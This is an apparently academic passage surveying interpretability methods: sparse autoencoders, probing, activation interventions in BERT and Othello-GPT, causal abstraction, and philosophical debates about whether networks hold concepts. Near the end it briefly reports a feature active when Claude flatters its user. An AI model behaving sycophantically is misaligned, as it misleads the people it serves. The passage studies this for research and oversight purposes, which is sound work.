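A related problem is absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues found in features for the first letters of words. A feature that seems to stand for "starts with S" can fail to activate on the word "short" because a narrower feature for "short" already carries that information. The reason is the same as with the coloured shapes: "short" always starts with S, so using one entry for both facts is penalised less than using two. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against inferring from an inactive feature that the information is absent. An engineer might easily make this mistake when the feature's label matches the information they are looking for.

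One label may also fit several unrelated features, a problem that Lamsiyah and colleagues call descriptive collision. The usual test does little to prevent this. Suppose a feature labelled "dance" responds only to ballroom dances. Few of the 50 random texts that don't activate it will mention ballet, so the label will predict nearly all of them correctly. Researchers would have to include texts about ballet and folk dancing to expose the error. Similar checks have cast doubt on features that researchers had connected with reasoning. Such a feature may respond to phrases that often accompany reasoning, in which case inserting those phrases can activate it. Rewording a text without changing its meaning can test whether the feature responds to the reasoning itself.

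### Positive results and proposed repairs

Some comparisons with random networks do favour the trained ones. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that a trained one-layer transformer scored clearly higher on interpretability than a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger difference in their smallest models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on networks that had learned chess from lists of moves, and found much more meaningful structure in them than in random networks.

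Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. Another possible reason is that Karvonen and colleagues compared the features with known facts about the board. What is on a square usually depends on many earlier moves, so a feature for a single move isn't enough to determine it. A comparable test for language models would use properties that no single word reveals.

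Samuel Marks and colleagues used features to trace how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and interventions on those features supported their account. This is evidence that some features play a causal role in that task, but it doesn't extend to the thousands of features that nobody has tested in this way.

Most proposed fixes change the structure that an autoencoder can find. Matryoshka autoencoders contain smaller dictionaries nested within larger ones, and each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activation by itself. With coloured shapes, training an inner dictionary of six directions would favour the colours and shapes, because any six of the nine combinations would leave some inputs out. But researchers wouldn't know in advance that six was the right number. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered slightly more of the moderately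 common directions but missed some of the most common ones.

Other designs use groups of directions for concepts that need several dimensions, or train on selected texts to find rare concepts. Each adds an assumption about features, and its results depend on whether that assumption is true of the model.

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate different aspects of feature quality separately. An autoencoder may recover known directions, have features with accurate descriptions, identify variables that the model uses, or improve performance on some task, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. They consider a description weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples, and better supported if it predicts activity on new texts. The strongest support comes from testing the description on difficult counterexamples and showing that it fits similar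 features less well. Most automatic labels that pass the usual test would reach only the middle level.

A proposed experiment would bear directly on whether features belong to the model. Researchers would match features from different runs, paraphrases and languages, then check whether changing the matched features has the same effect. They would compare the results with those for unmatched features that are active equally often. If a match between features predicted that they had the same effect, that would be much better evidence than a shared label, because it would connect what the autoencoders find to what the network does.

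## Does changing the activation settle the matter?

A probe's score doesn't depend on what the later layers do, so it can't show that they use a property. An intervention can, because it changes only the activation, and any difference in the output must come from that change.

Researchers usually intervene by removing a property, adding a direction, or swapping in part of the activation from another input. Each method needs an assumption about which part of the activation carries the property, and most objections to interventions are objections to that assumption.

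### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which properties BERT uses when it predicts words. They took these steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe reads. For a single direction w of length 1, this replaces h with h − (w·h)w, which has no component along w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until linear probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
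4. Pass the changed activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly. Deleting directions could harm BERT whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The procedure might also remove other properties that correlate with the target, so they gave the correct labels back to the network, retrained the later part, and checked whether accuracy recovered.

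| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions | After giving back the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |

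The clearest result is for part of speech. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. The recovery is a less convincing check because accuracy ended up above its starting level, so the labels or the extra training must have added something new.

Phrase starts show the opposite pattern. A probe could accurately decode whether a word began a phrase, yet removing this information made BERT slightly better at predicting words. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to show that this holds in general.

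Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT relies on grammatical relations, but their evidence for this is weaker because they deleted 738 directions from an activation with 768 dimensions. Deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

These figures come from runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in training, accuracy was 57 per cent. Removing part of speech lowered it to 33 per cent, and removing the random directions lowered it to 55 per cent, so BERT seems to use part of speech in both settings.

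A negative result applies only to the layer tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers could still extract the property nonlinearly and use it.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Removing a property shows whether the network depends on it, but not whether the network treats the state as standing for that property. Othello-GPT allows a more specific test because the rules of Othello determine what should follow from a change to the board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so changing the colour of one disc can change which moves are legal.

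In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It had eight layers, with activations of 512 numbers. Their best probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

They then used the probes to edit the board. Starting from an activation x that the probe read as board B, they chose a board B′ that differed in one square and changed x to reduce the probe's loss L on B′:

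x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's prediction and α sets the size of each step. The procedure adjusts the activation while keeping the probe's weights fixed, the reverse of training a probe. After a single edit, later layers partly restored the square's original state because they also draw on activations from earlier moves. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards.

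To score the result, they took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Across 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network scored against the same altered boards. On another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

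The unreachable boards are the most persuasive part of the experiment. The network could not have seen a game that led to one, yet its predictions followed the rules for the edited board. We would expect this if the state stood for the disc on that square, and it is hard to explain if the edit only disrupted the network.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to find out which squares mattered to a given move. They edited each square's state in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random legal games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned something about strategy. The resulting maps avoid a problem with pixel scores because the researchers had already tested what each edited state stood for.

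In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. The accuracy of linear probes then rose from about 75 to 99.6 per cent.

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. No weighted sum of "mine" and "black's turn" can separate these two cases from the two in which the disc is white, so a linear probe fails on colour even when both features are easy to read.

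With the new labels, a single addition at each layer was enough to edit the board:

x′ = x + αd

where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors, against 0.12 for the more complicated method and 2.72 with no edit. Making an occupied square empty left 0.02 errors, against 2.73.

If the network always worked out the board before choosing a legal move, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable first, even when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, or only the squares on which the legal moves depended. Edits still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.11 errors against 1.99. The network therefore seems to use the board but also to have a quicker way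 to find moves when few empty squares are left.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. The similarity makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but the edits are still the best evidence that a network uses the board to choose moves.

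In Harding's terms, the experiments provide good evidence of information and use. They also come close to testing misrepresentation, but they replace a correct board with an incorrect one, and her "correct" intervention would do the reverse. It would start from one of the network's rare illegal moves, check whether the board decoded by the probe had a wrong square, and see whether correcting that square also corrected the move.

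### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can generalise this kind of test by writing down the algorithm they think a network follows. According to causal abstraction, the network implements that algorithm if matching interventions on the two lead to matching outputs.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four inputs. The answer is "yes" if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. One algorithm for this computes a variable a, for whether the first pair is equal, and a variable b for the second pair, then checks whether a and b agree. To test whether a network does the same, researchers swap activations between two inputs:

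1. Choose a base input, such as A A B B. Both variables are true, so the answer is "yes".
2. Choose a source input, such as C D E F. Both variables are false, so the answer is again "yes".
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give a its value from the source. Now a is false and b is true, so the answer is "no".
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the part of its activation matched to a with the same part from the source. See whether it also answers "no".

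Neither input leads to "no" by itself, so the network can't pass by repeating its answer to either one. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Finding what to swap is difficult because a variable need not correspond to particular units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. They apply φ to both activations, swap the coordinates matched to the variable a, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and continue the run. Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, trains φ so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The map is usually a rotation because researchers assume that variables correspond to directions.

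*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network. Locating them requires a stricter definition that assigns each one its own block of the network's variables, though some of the network's variables may belong to no block.

### Any network, any algorithm

The training step makes the test easier to pass. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible map at all, researchers can match a network to any algorithm for its task. They assume that:

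- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as sentences can;
- different inputs always have different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

In the proof, no two inputs share an activation, so an unrestricted map can treat each activation as a label for its input. After a swap, the coordinates contain enough information to work out the algorithm's answer. The reverse map only has to send each combination of coordinates to an activation that produces that answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The swap therefore succeeds because the map itself computes the algorithm's answer.

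In practice, limited maps can cause the same problem. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Ann and Ben met at the shop. Ben gave the book to", where the next word should be "Ann". In the algorithm they tested, one variable records whether the first or the second person is giving, and the answer is the other person. With a flexible non-linear map, swaps matched this algorithm almost perfectly even in models with random weights. They also succeeded in two small models that never learned the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these cases suggest that the problem extends beyond what the theorem proves.

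One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model was trained, and their success roughly followed the model's progress on the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

This restriction is justified only if networks encode the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical defence of the approach, reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear encodings in small recurrent networks. This only weakly supports using linear maps, because researchers who search with them are unlikely to find non-linear variables. In Othello-GPT, an apparently non-linear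 encoding turned out to be linear once researchers found better labels, but nobody can be sure in advance that such labels exist.

A better reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on sentences with one set of names, and the maps did badly on sentences with different names. If they had found a variable for who is giving, new names should have made little difference. The maps did do well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. The choice of test inputs therefore matters as much for these maps as for probes.

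### Edits that work by another route

Interventions can also mislead when the maps are simple. Training shapes how a network responds to the activations that real inputs produce, but an edit may create an activation that no input would produce. We may learn little about how the network normally works from its response to such an activation. Adding a large multiple of a steering direction can have this effect. A swap can too, because two natural activations may combine into an unnatural one.

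Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 how changing an activation could create the illusion that a network represents a property. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the illusion combines a direction that tracks the property but doesn't affect the output with a "dormant" direction that could affect the output but is always zero on real inputs.

Suppose these are two units of a network, written (tracking, dormant). On a base input where the property is absent they are (−1, 0), and on a source input where it is present they are (1, 0). A researcher swaps the component along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The result is:

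(−1, 0) + [v·(1, 0) − v·(−1, 0)]v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes because the dormant unit has gone from 0 to 1. On real inputs, nothing along v affects the output, so this change doesn't show that the network reads the property from v. The network may well use the property, but if so it reads it from somewhere else.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using directions disconnected from the output doesn't make an edit inherently wrong. This is reasonable, since a network could spread a variable over several directions, only some of which affect later layers. But in the example above, the effect depends entirely on a value that never normally occurs. Researchers can check for this by measuring how activations vary on real inputs along each part of the direction they edit.

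That check would miss the related problem that gives *Parasite Features* its title. Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. They then add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

To see how an edit could still exploit this unit, suppose it is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and that another direction, which controls the verb, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The activation for "the man next to the counter" is then (−2, −1), and the one for "the woman next to the counter" is (2, −1). Swapping the component along the same diagonal into the first sentence gives:

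(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

The value along the verb direction is now plural, so the model predicts "are". The gender and verb directions are both active on ordinary inputs, unlike Makelov's dormant one, but the model never connects them. A researcher might still wrongly conclude that the model has a feature linking the subject's gender to the verb's number.

In this case, the researcher should be able to spot the problem from the model's ordinary outputs, because the model correctly uses "is" after both "man" and "woman". A false feature that fit the ordinary outputs would be harder to catch. Sutter and colleagues report parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps that were only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that behaving correctly under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a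 feature to be faithful to the network.

A probe finds a direction that separates inputs by a property, and a steering experiment finds a direction that changes the output. Their result means that finding both does not show that the network has a single state that does both. In the two worked examples, swapping either coordinate separately has no effect, which exposes the illusion. In a real network, researchers usually don't know how to divide the direction into the right parts, so they would have to try several plausible divisions.

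### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if an intervention works through the network's normal pathway, that pathway may not be the only one that produces the behaviour. A circuit is a set of components that researchers think produces some behaviour, and redundant components can make its role hard to establish.

For example, suppose that two units are both 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the next layer produces "are" if either unit is 1. If researchers remove only one unit, the model still produces "are" after plural subjects, so neither unit seems necessary. If they set either unit to 1 for a singular subject, the model produces "are", so each unit seems sufficient. Researchers can see that the model depends on the pair only by removing both units at once.

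Joshi and colleagues argue that papers often make the corresponding mistake with swaps. A successful swap into a set of components shows that changing them is sufficient to shift the output, but papers may then call the set "the mechanism". This implies that the components are necessary and that no other set would do, and the swap tested neither claim. Joshi and colleagues support a proposal to test both directions, by restoring a behaviour in a disrupted run and by disrupting it in a normal one.

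*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why evidence may fail to single out an explanation. The first is underspecification, where several explanations fit because the data are too limited, as when length and tense always vary together. Researchers can address this by restricting the explanations they consider, for example by preferring simpler ones. The second is overdetermination, where the network actually has several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. The remedy in that case is more targeted interventions.

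The paper cites work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. If two redundant circuits each produce a behaviour, both descriptions can be true, as with the plural units. But if two explanations disagree about whether a network computes a particular variable, at least one of them is wrong, and an experiment that both pass can't show which. We don't know how often this happens in large language models, because nobody can search them exhaustively.

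Joshi and colleagues add that researchers don't always need to find a single explanation. Finding the group of directions that jointly carry a concept may be enough to steer a model. Researchers would need to separate the directions within that group to edit one piece of knowledge without affecting others, or to show that one particular direction represents the concept.

### What each kind of evidence supports

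Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels, which they take from Judea Pearl's work on causation. They illustrate them with refusal:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes at this point affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new attempts to get around it |
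| Counterfactual: on one prompt that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. Researchers can still test whether changing an activation leads to a refusal, by running the network on the same prompt again with only that activation changed. But they can't tell from the result whether they changed only the information about refusal or also changed, say, how harmful the request seemed.

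In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half used words that could imply a higher level of evidence than the experiments provided. Some of these words, such as "encodes", may be shorthand that specialists don't take literally, so the figure is not a count of false claims.

The same caution applies to steering. If adding a direction makes a model more honest, researchers have found a way to control its honesty, but the direction might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the direction works on different kinds of input, has specific effects, and combines predictably with other interventions before concluding that it corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. The edits to Othello-GPT come closer to this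 standard than most steering experiments, because the rules of the game determine which moves should be legal after each edit.

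## Which concept does the network represent, if any?

Researchers can give a state the wrong label even if it carries information about the property they name, affects the output in the expected way and is sometimes in error. This happens when another property passes the same tests.

### The subject or the nearest noun

Suppose a network fills the gap in a sentence with "is" or "are". One of its units is 1 if the last noun before the gap is plural and 0 if it is singular. The network writes "are" when the unit is 1 and "is" when it is 0. In 95 per cent of sentences, the last noun before the gap has the same number (singular or plural) as the subject, usually because it is the subject. But in "The key to the cabinets ___ on the table", the subject is "key" and the last noun before the gap is "cabinets", so the network wrongly writes "are".

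Researchers who don't know how the unit works suspect that it represents the subject's number. They collect sentences in which half the subjects are plural, and get these results:

- A probe that reads the unit predicts the subject's number with 95 per cent accuracy.
- When they fix the unit at 1, the network always writes "are", and the share of correct verbs falls from 95 to 50 per cent.
- When they take the sentences that the network got wrong and reset the unit to match the subject, the network gets all of them right.

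These are the results we would expect if the unit represented the subject's number, and Harding's formal definitions don't expose the problem. Write Z for the subject's number, N for the nearest noun's number and u for the unit's value. Suppose that nothing else in the layer carries information about Z or N, and that mismatches are equally common for singular and plural subjects. Then:

I(Z; u) = 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits

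I(N; u) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The unit therefore carries information about both N and Z. The ablation test is supposed to separate such cases by removing information about one property and keeping information about the others, but no change to this unit can remove one and keep the other. Researchers therefore can't test for either property while controlling for the other, and if they don't think of N, Z will pass the test.

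The test for error even favours the subject's number over the nearest noun's. The unit is always right about the nearest noun's number, so none of the network's failures come from a mistake about it, and researchers have nothing to correct. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that the possibility of misrepresentation is more useful for testing whether a theory of content is adequate than for determining what a state represents. The example supports him, because we can't say whether the unit is in error until we have decided what it is supposed to indicate.

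Jerry Fodor called this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose a mental state usually occurs when someone sees a horse, but sometimes when they see a cow on a dark night. Intuitively, the state represents horses, and the cow caused a mistake. But the state tracks *horse, or cow on a dark night* perfectly, and if that is its content, there was no mistake. Likewise, if the unit represents plural subjects, its response to the cabinets is a mistake, but if it represents plural nearest nouns, whether or not they are subjects, the response is correct.

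Theories of content disagree about this case. Training kept the unit because it usually matched the subject, so if a state represents whatever made it useful, the unit represents the subject's number. Neander would probably choose the nearest noun, just as she holds that the toad's states represent small, dark, moving objects and not food. Fodor's own solution also favors the nearest noun. He proposed that a state represents horses if cows trigger it only because horses do, and not the other way round. Similarly, the unit would stop tracking subjects if it stopped responding to nearest nouns, but it would still respond to nearest nouns if they stopped matching subjects.

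Researchers can find out what the unit will do without settling this dispute. They can write 200 sentences, in half of which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. The unit will match the subject in 100 of them and the nearest noun in all 200. An engineer who wants to predict which new sentences the network will get wrong should therefore use the label "nearest noun", while "subject's number" helps to explain why training produced the unit.

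This experiment depends on somebody thinking of the nearest noun. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, connects the problem to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation on a list may only be the best of a bad lot, because the true one may not be on the list. Räz applies this to network dissection, which chooses each unit's label from a fixed set. His advice to look for agreement between methods would not have helped here. The probe, the ablation and the correction all agreed, but this was weak evidence because they used the same labels and the same kinds of sentence.

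### What do truth probes detect?

Probes for truth raise the same problem in real language models. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes on LLaMA sometimes did worse than chance on negated statements. This is more informative than a score of 50 per cent, which we would expect if the probes had found nothing useful there.

A probe could do worse than chance on negated statements if it detects whether the things in a statement go together, as Paris and the capital of France do. It would give the same answer for "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", so if it classified 90 per cent of plain statements correctly, it would classify only 10 per cent of their negations correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did not fail this consistently, so they may have detected a mixture of properties.

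Later experiments were more successful. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Kelly reviews them and reports that truth directions learned from statements in one domain also work in others, and that moving activations along these directions changes how often a model makes true statements. Kelly takes the transfer between domains as confirmation that models encode truth itself rather than superficial properties of the training examples.

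This conclusion is too strong. Transfer rules out a direction that works only for, say, geography, but at least two other properties would transfer just as well. A model might encode whether people commonly believe a statement, or whether somebody is likely to write it. For simple facts, these usually coincide with truth, and researchers need other statements to separate them:

| Statement | True? | Commonly believed? | Likely to be written? |
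|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of Peru | No | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of Peru | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Botanically, a banana is a berry | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a test set contains 900 statements like the first two, 50 popular myths like the one about the Great Wall, and 50 surprising truths like the one about bananas. A probe that detects common belief will classify the first 900 correctly and the other 100 incorrectly. Its overall accuracy will be 90 per cent, but its accuracy will be zero on the statements where truth and common belief differ. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on those statements separately.

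Steering raises the same problem. Pushing activations towards "commonly believed" would also make a model say more true things, because most common beliefs about simple matters are true. A better experiment would push the activations and then ask whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The model should become more likely to say no if the direction stands for truth, and more likely to say yes if it stands for common belief.

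The way models learn gives some reason to take the rivals seriously. A model trained only to predict text has to predict myths and novels as well as encyclopaedias, so training could favour a state that tracks what a given kind of writer would say. Further training for factual accuracy could favour a state that tracks truth, but only if the people or programs that score the answers mark myths as wrong. If they mark a misconception as correct, training will reward the model for repeating it.

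Experiments with invented worlds avoid some of these difficulties. Chalmers describes one in which Belinda Li and colleagues studied a model trained on texts about miniature worlds. After a text containing a sentence like "The key is in the chest", their probes could detect whether the chest contained the key. Common belief can't explain this result, because nobody has a general belief about this key and the same statement can be true in one text and false in another. The model's internal state might still track what the text reports rather than what is true in the invented world. A story in which a character lies about the key would help distinguish these possibilities.

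Chalmers points out that it is much harder to know the truth about every statement outside such worlds. If people label the statements, the labels record what those people believe, so researchers can't use the dataset to tell whether the network represents truth or the labellers' beliefs. To separate the two, they need another source of labels, such as a calculator for the products of large numbers, about which nobody has an opinion in advance.

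Particle physicists have tested a proposal about what a network represents in a different way, by removing the information from the data. Boge and de Regt explain in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* that physicists look for new particles partly by calculating a quantity called invariant mass from the momenta of the particles they detect. Chang and colleagues (2018) used a network that could separate signs of a new particle from background events without being given this mass. When they reweighted the events so that every mass was equally common, the network could no longer separate the two.

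This is good evidence that the network's success depended on information about mass. It doesn't show that the network had a state for mass itself, since a network that computed the square of the mass would have failed in the same way. Researchers could adapt the method to truth by choosing statements so that half the common beliefs are false and half the uncommon ones are true. A probe could not then succeed by detecting only whether a statement is commonly believed.

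### When is a state a concept?

Even if researchers label a state correctly, it may not qualify as a concept. Boge's modest standard for animals and networks includes two tests.

One test is recombination, which Boge takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. A creature that can represent a red square and a blue circle should also be able to represent a red circle. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels propose a more specific version, based on Irene Pepperberg's experiments with a parrot named Alex. Pepperberg showed Alex pairs of objects, some of which he had never seen before, and asked what was the same or different about them. To answer "colour" or "shape", he had to do more than react to each object as a whole.

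Newen and Bartels conclude that having one concept requires a small network of others, which they call a minimal semantic net. To have the concept *red*, a creature needs a concept of a contrasting colour and concepts of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as *round* and *square*. It must be able to combine colours with shapes, but not one shape with another. Researchers should credit a creature with such a net if that is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour.

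The other test is independence from the stimulus, the ability to represent something that isn't present. Many animals can represent a distant place and reach it by a new route. Boge's automatic door fails this test because its signal for *person* occurs only when something interrupts the beam.

Language models now provide some evidence on both tests, recombination and independence from the stimulus. Chalmers describes work on recombination by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe for people's names and another for countries, then used a third to detect which name went with which country in an activation. Together, the probes could decode statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". This suggests that the model has reusable parts for Greg and Italy that it can combine in different ways. As evidence of independence, Kelly cites researchers who traced the steps inside Anthropic's Claude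 3.5 Haiku and found that it plans lines of poetry before writing them. Some of its states therefore seem to concern words it has not yet written, though this is weaker than representing an absent object.

Boge's main evidence against attributing concepts to networks comes from image generators. David Bau and colleagues (2018) found units in one such network that matched trees, and the more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees the network drew. These units do some of what a concept of trees does when a person draws. But the network also had units that added greyish-violet smudges to its pictures, including pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that any semantic net in the network would therefore link beds to meaningless blobs, a connection a person would not learn. He finds it more plausible that the network had only learned which patterns of pixels occur together.

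The smudges are weak evidence for this conclusion. A painter with a dirty brush may leave smudges on every bed she paints and still have the concept *bed*. Boge would need to show that the smudges affect what the network treats as a bed, not only what it draws. His argument about plasticity is better. People can extend a concept by connecting it to new ones, as biology students do when they learn that epigenetics is more than a word that sounds like "genetics". A network that had learned only to draw convincing bedrooms would be unlikely to have developed this ability.

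His notion of a functional concept proxy, something that functions as a concept would on some tasks but not on others, also helps describe the nearest-noun unit. For choosing verbs, the unit functions as the concept *subject's number* would when the nearest noun matches the subject in number, but not otherwise. Calling the unit a proxy, rather than labeling it "subject's number", gives researchers a reason to look for the boundary between the sentences where it works and those where it fails.

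Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that models have conceptual understanding, or at least a functional analogue of it, when they connect many different manifestations of a thing through a single internal state. Their main example is a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It activates for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It is also fairly specific, since its strongest activations occur only for the bridge itself. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

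The steering result shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes, but a value ten times the maximum never occurs in ordinary use. Beckmann and Queloz also connect Claude's false claim with the requirement that people can apply a concept incorrectly. But the researchers forced the feature to be active, so the false claim doesn't show that Claude ever misapplies the concept by itself. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, Beckmann and Queloz base the standard of correctness on the functions that training gives to internal states. That leads back to the disjunction problem, because training might have selected the feature for tracking the bridge or for tracking text about it.

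Their more persuasive evidence is the variety of inputs that activate a single feature. Another feature they describe responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes. These inputs share no obvious superficial property, which rules out many rival labels. Researchers would still need to find out whether the model can combine the feature freely with others, because activity on varied inputs doesn't show this.

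### Concepts without their own unit or name

Freiesleben doubts the more specific claim that networks store human concepts in single units. He accepts that networks may learn such concepts, but finds the evidence from network dissection unimpressive. In the best examples that Bau and colleagues (2017) show, the image regions that activate a unit overlap by at most 30 per cent with the regions that people marked. In ResNet, the image classifier that did best, only about a quarter of the listed concepts matched any unit, while *airplane* matched 37 units. A later study found that removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one case.

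Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference to how well ResNet recognises airplanes. That doesn't follow if the units are redundant, but the numbers are still evidence against the idea that one unit stands for *airplane* the way a word does. In other experiments he reviews, researchers sometimes improved a network's performance by discouraging units from responding selectively to one class, so a network evidently doesn't need a separate unit for each concept.

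A network's concepts may also differ from ours. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) made images in which a small amount of noise could destroy every useful pattern. A network trained on these images still did well on ordinary images, so the patterns must also have been useful there. Freiesleben gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which could help a network recognise them although people don't rely on it. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. A researcher with a list of English labels will miss the non-human ones or give them the nearest English word.

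Even a familiar label may fit badly, because the boundaries of each concept depend on the other concepts in the same domain. Räz illustrates this with a study of colour words by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues. Languages with fewer colour words also draw the boundaries between colours in different places. Räz suggests that a network with limited room for concepts may do the same. If so, a state that researchers label "blue" might cover some of what English speakers call green, and the researchers would need to map the neighbouring states to find out.

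### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers argues that even if researchers solved all these problems and could correctly list the concepts active in a model at each moment, they still wouldn't know what the model is doing. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". To tell these apart, researchers have to decode propositions, which describe how things are or should be.

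They also have to decode the model's attitude to each proposition. A model might represent that there will be a war because it predicts one, because it has one as a goal, or because a user asked it to suppose one. These states have the same content but would lead to very different behaviour. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and suppositions propositional attitudes, and Chalmers calls the project of finding them in AI systems propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is a "thought log" that would list a system's most important attitudes as they change.

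Most current methods don't identify a system's propositional attitudes. Sparse autoencoders, for example, list active features but don't show how the features combine into a proposition or what attitude the system has to it. Sometimes a feature doesn't represent a concept at all. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that is active when Claude flatters its user. Claude may be representing the concept of sycophancy, but Chalmers notes that a system can be sycophantic without having that concept, just as a person can. In that case, the feature would indicate how Claude is behaving, not what it is thinking about.

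Methods that edit facts deal with whole propositions, but their changes can be fragile. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could normally use that belief whether asked about the tower or about Rome.

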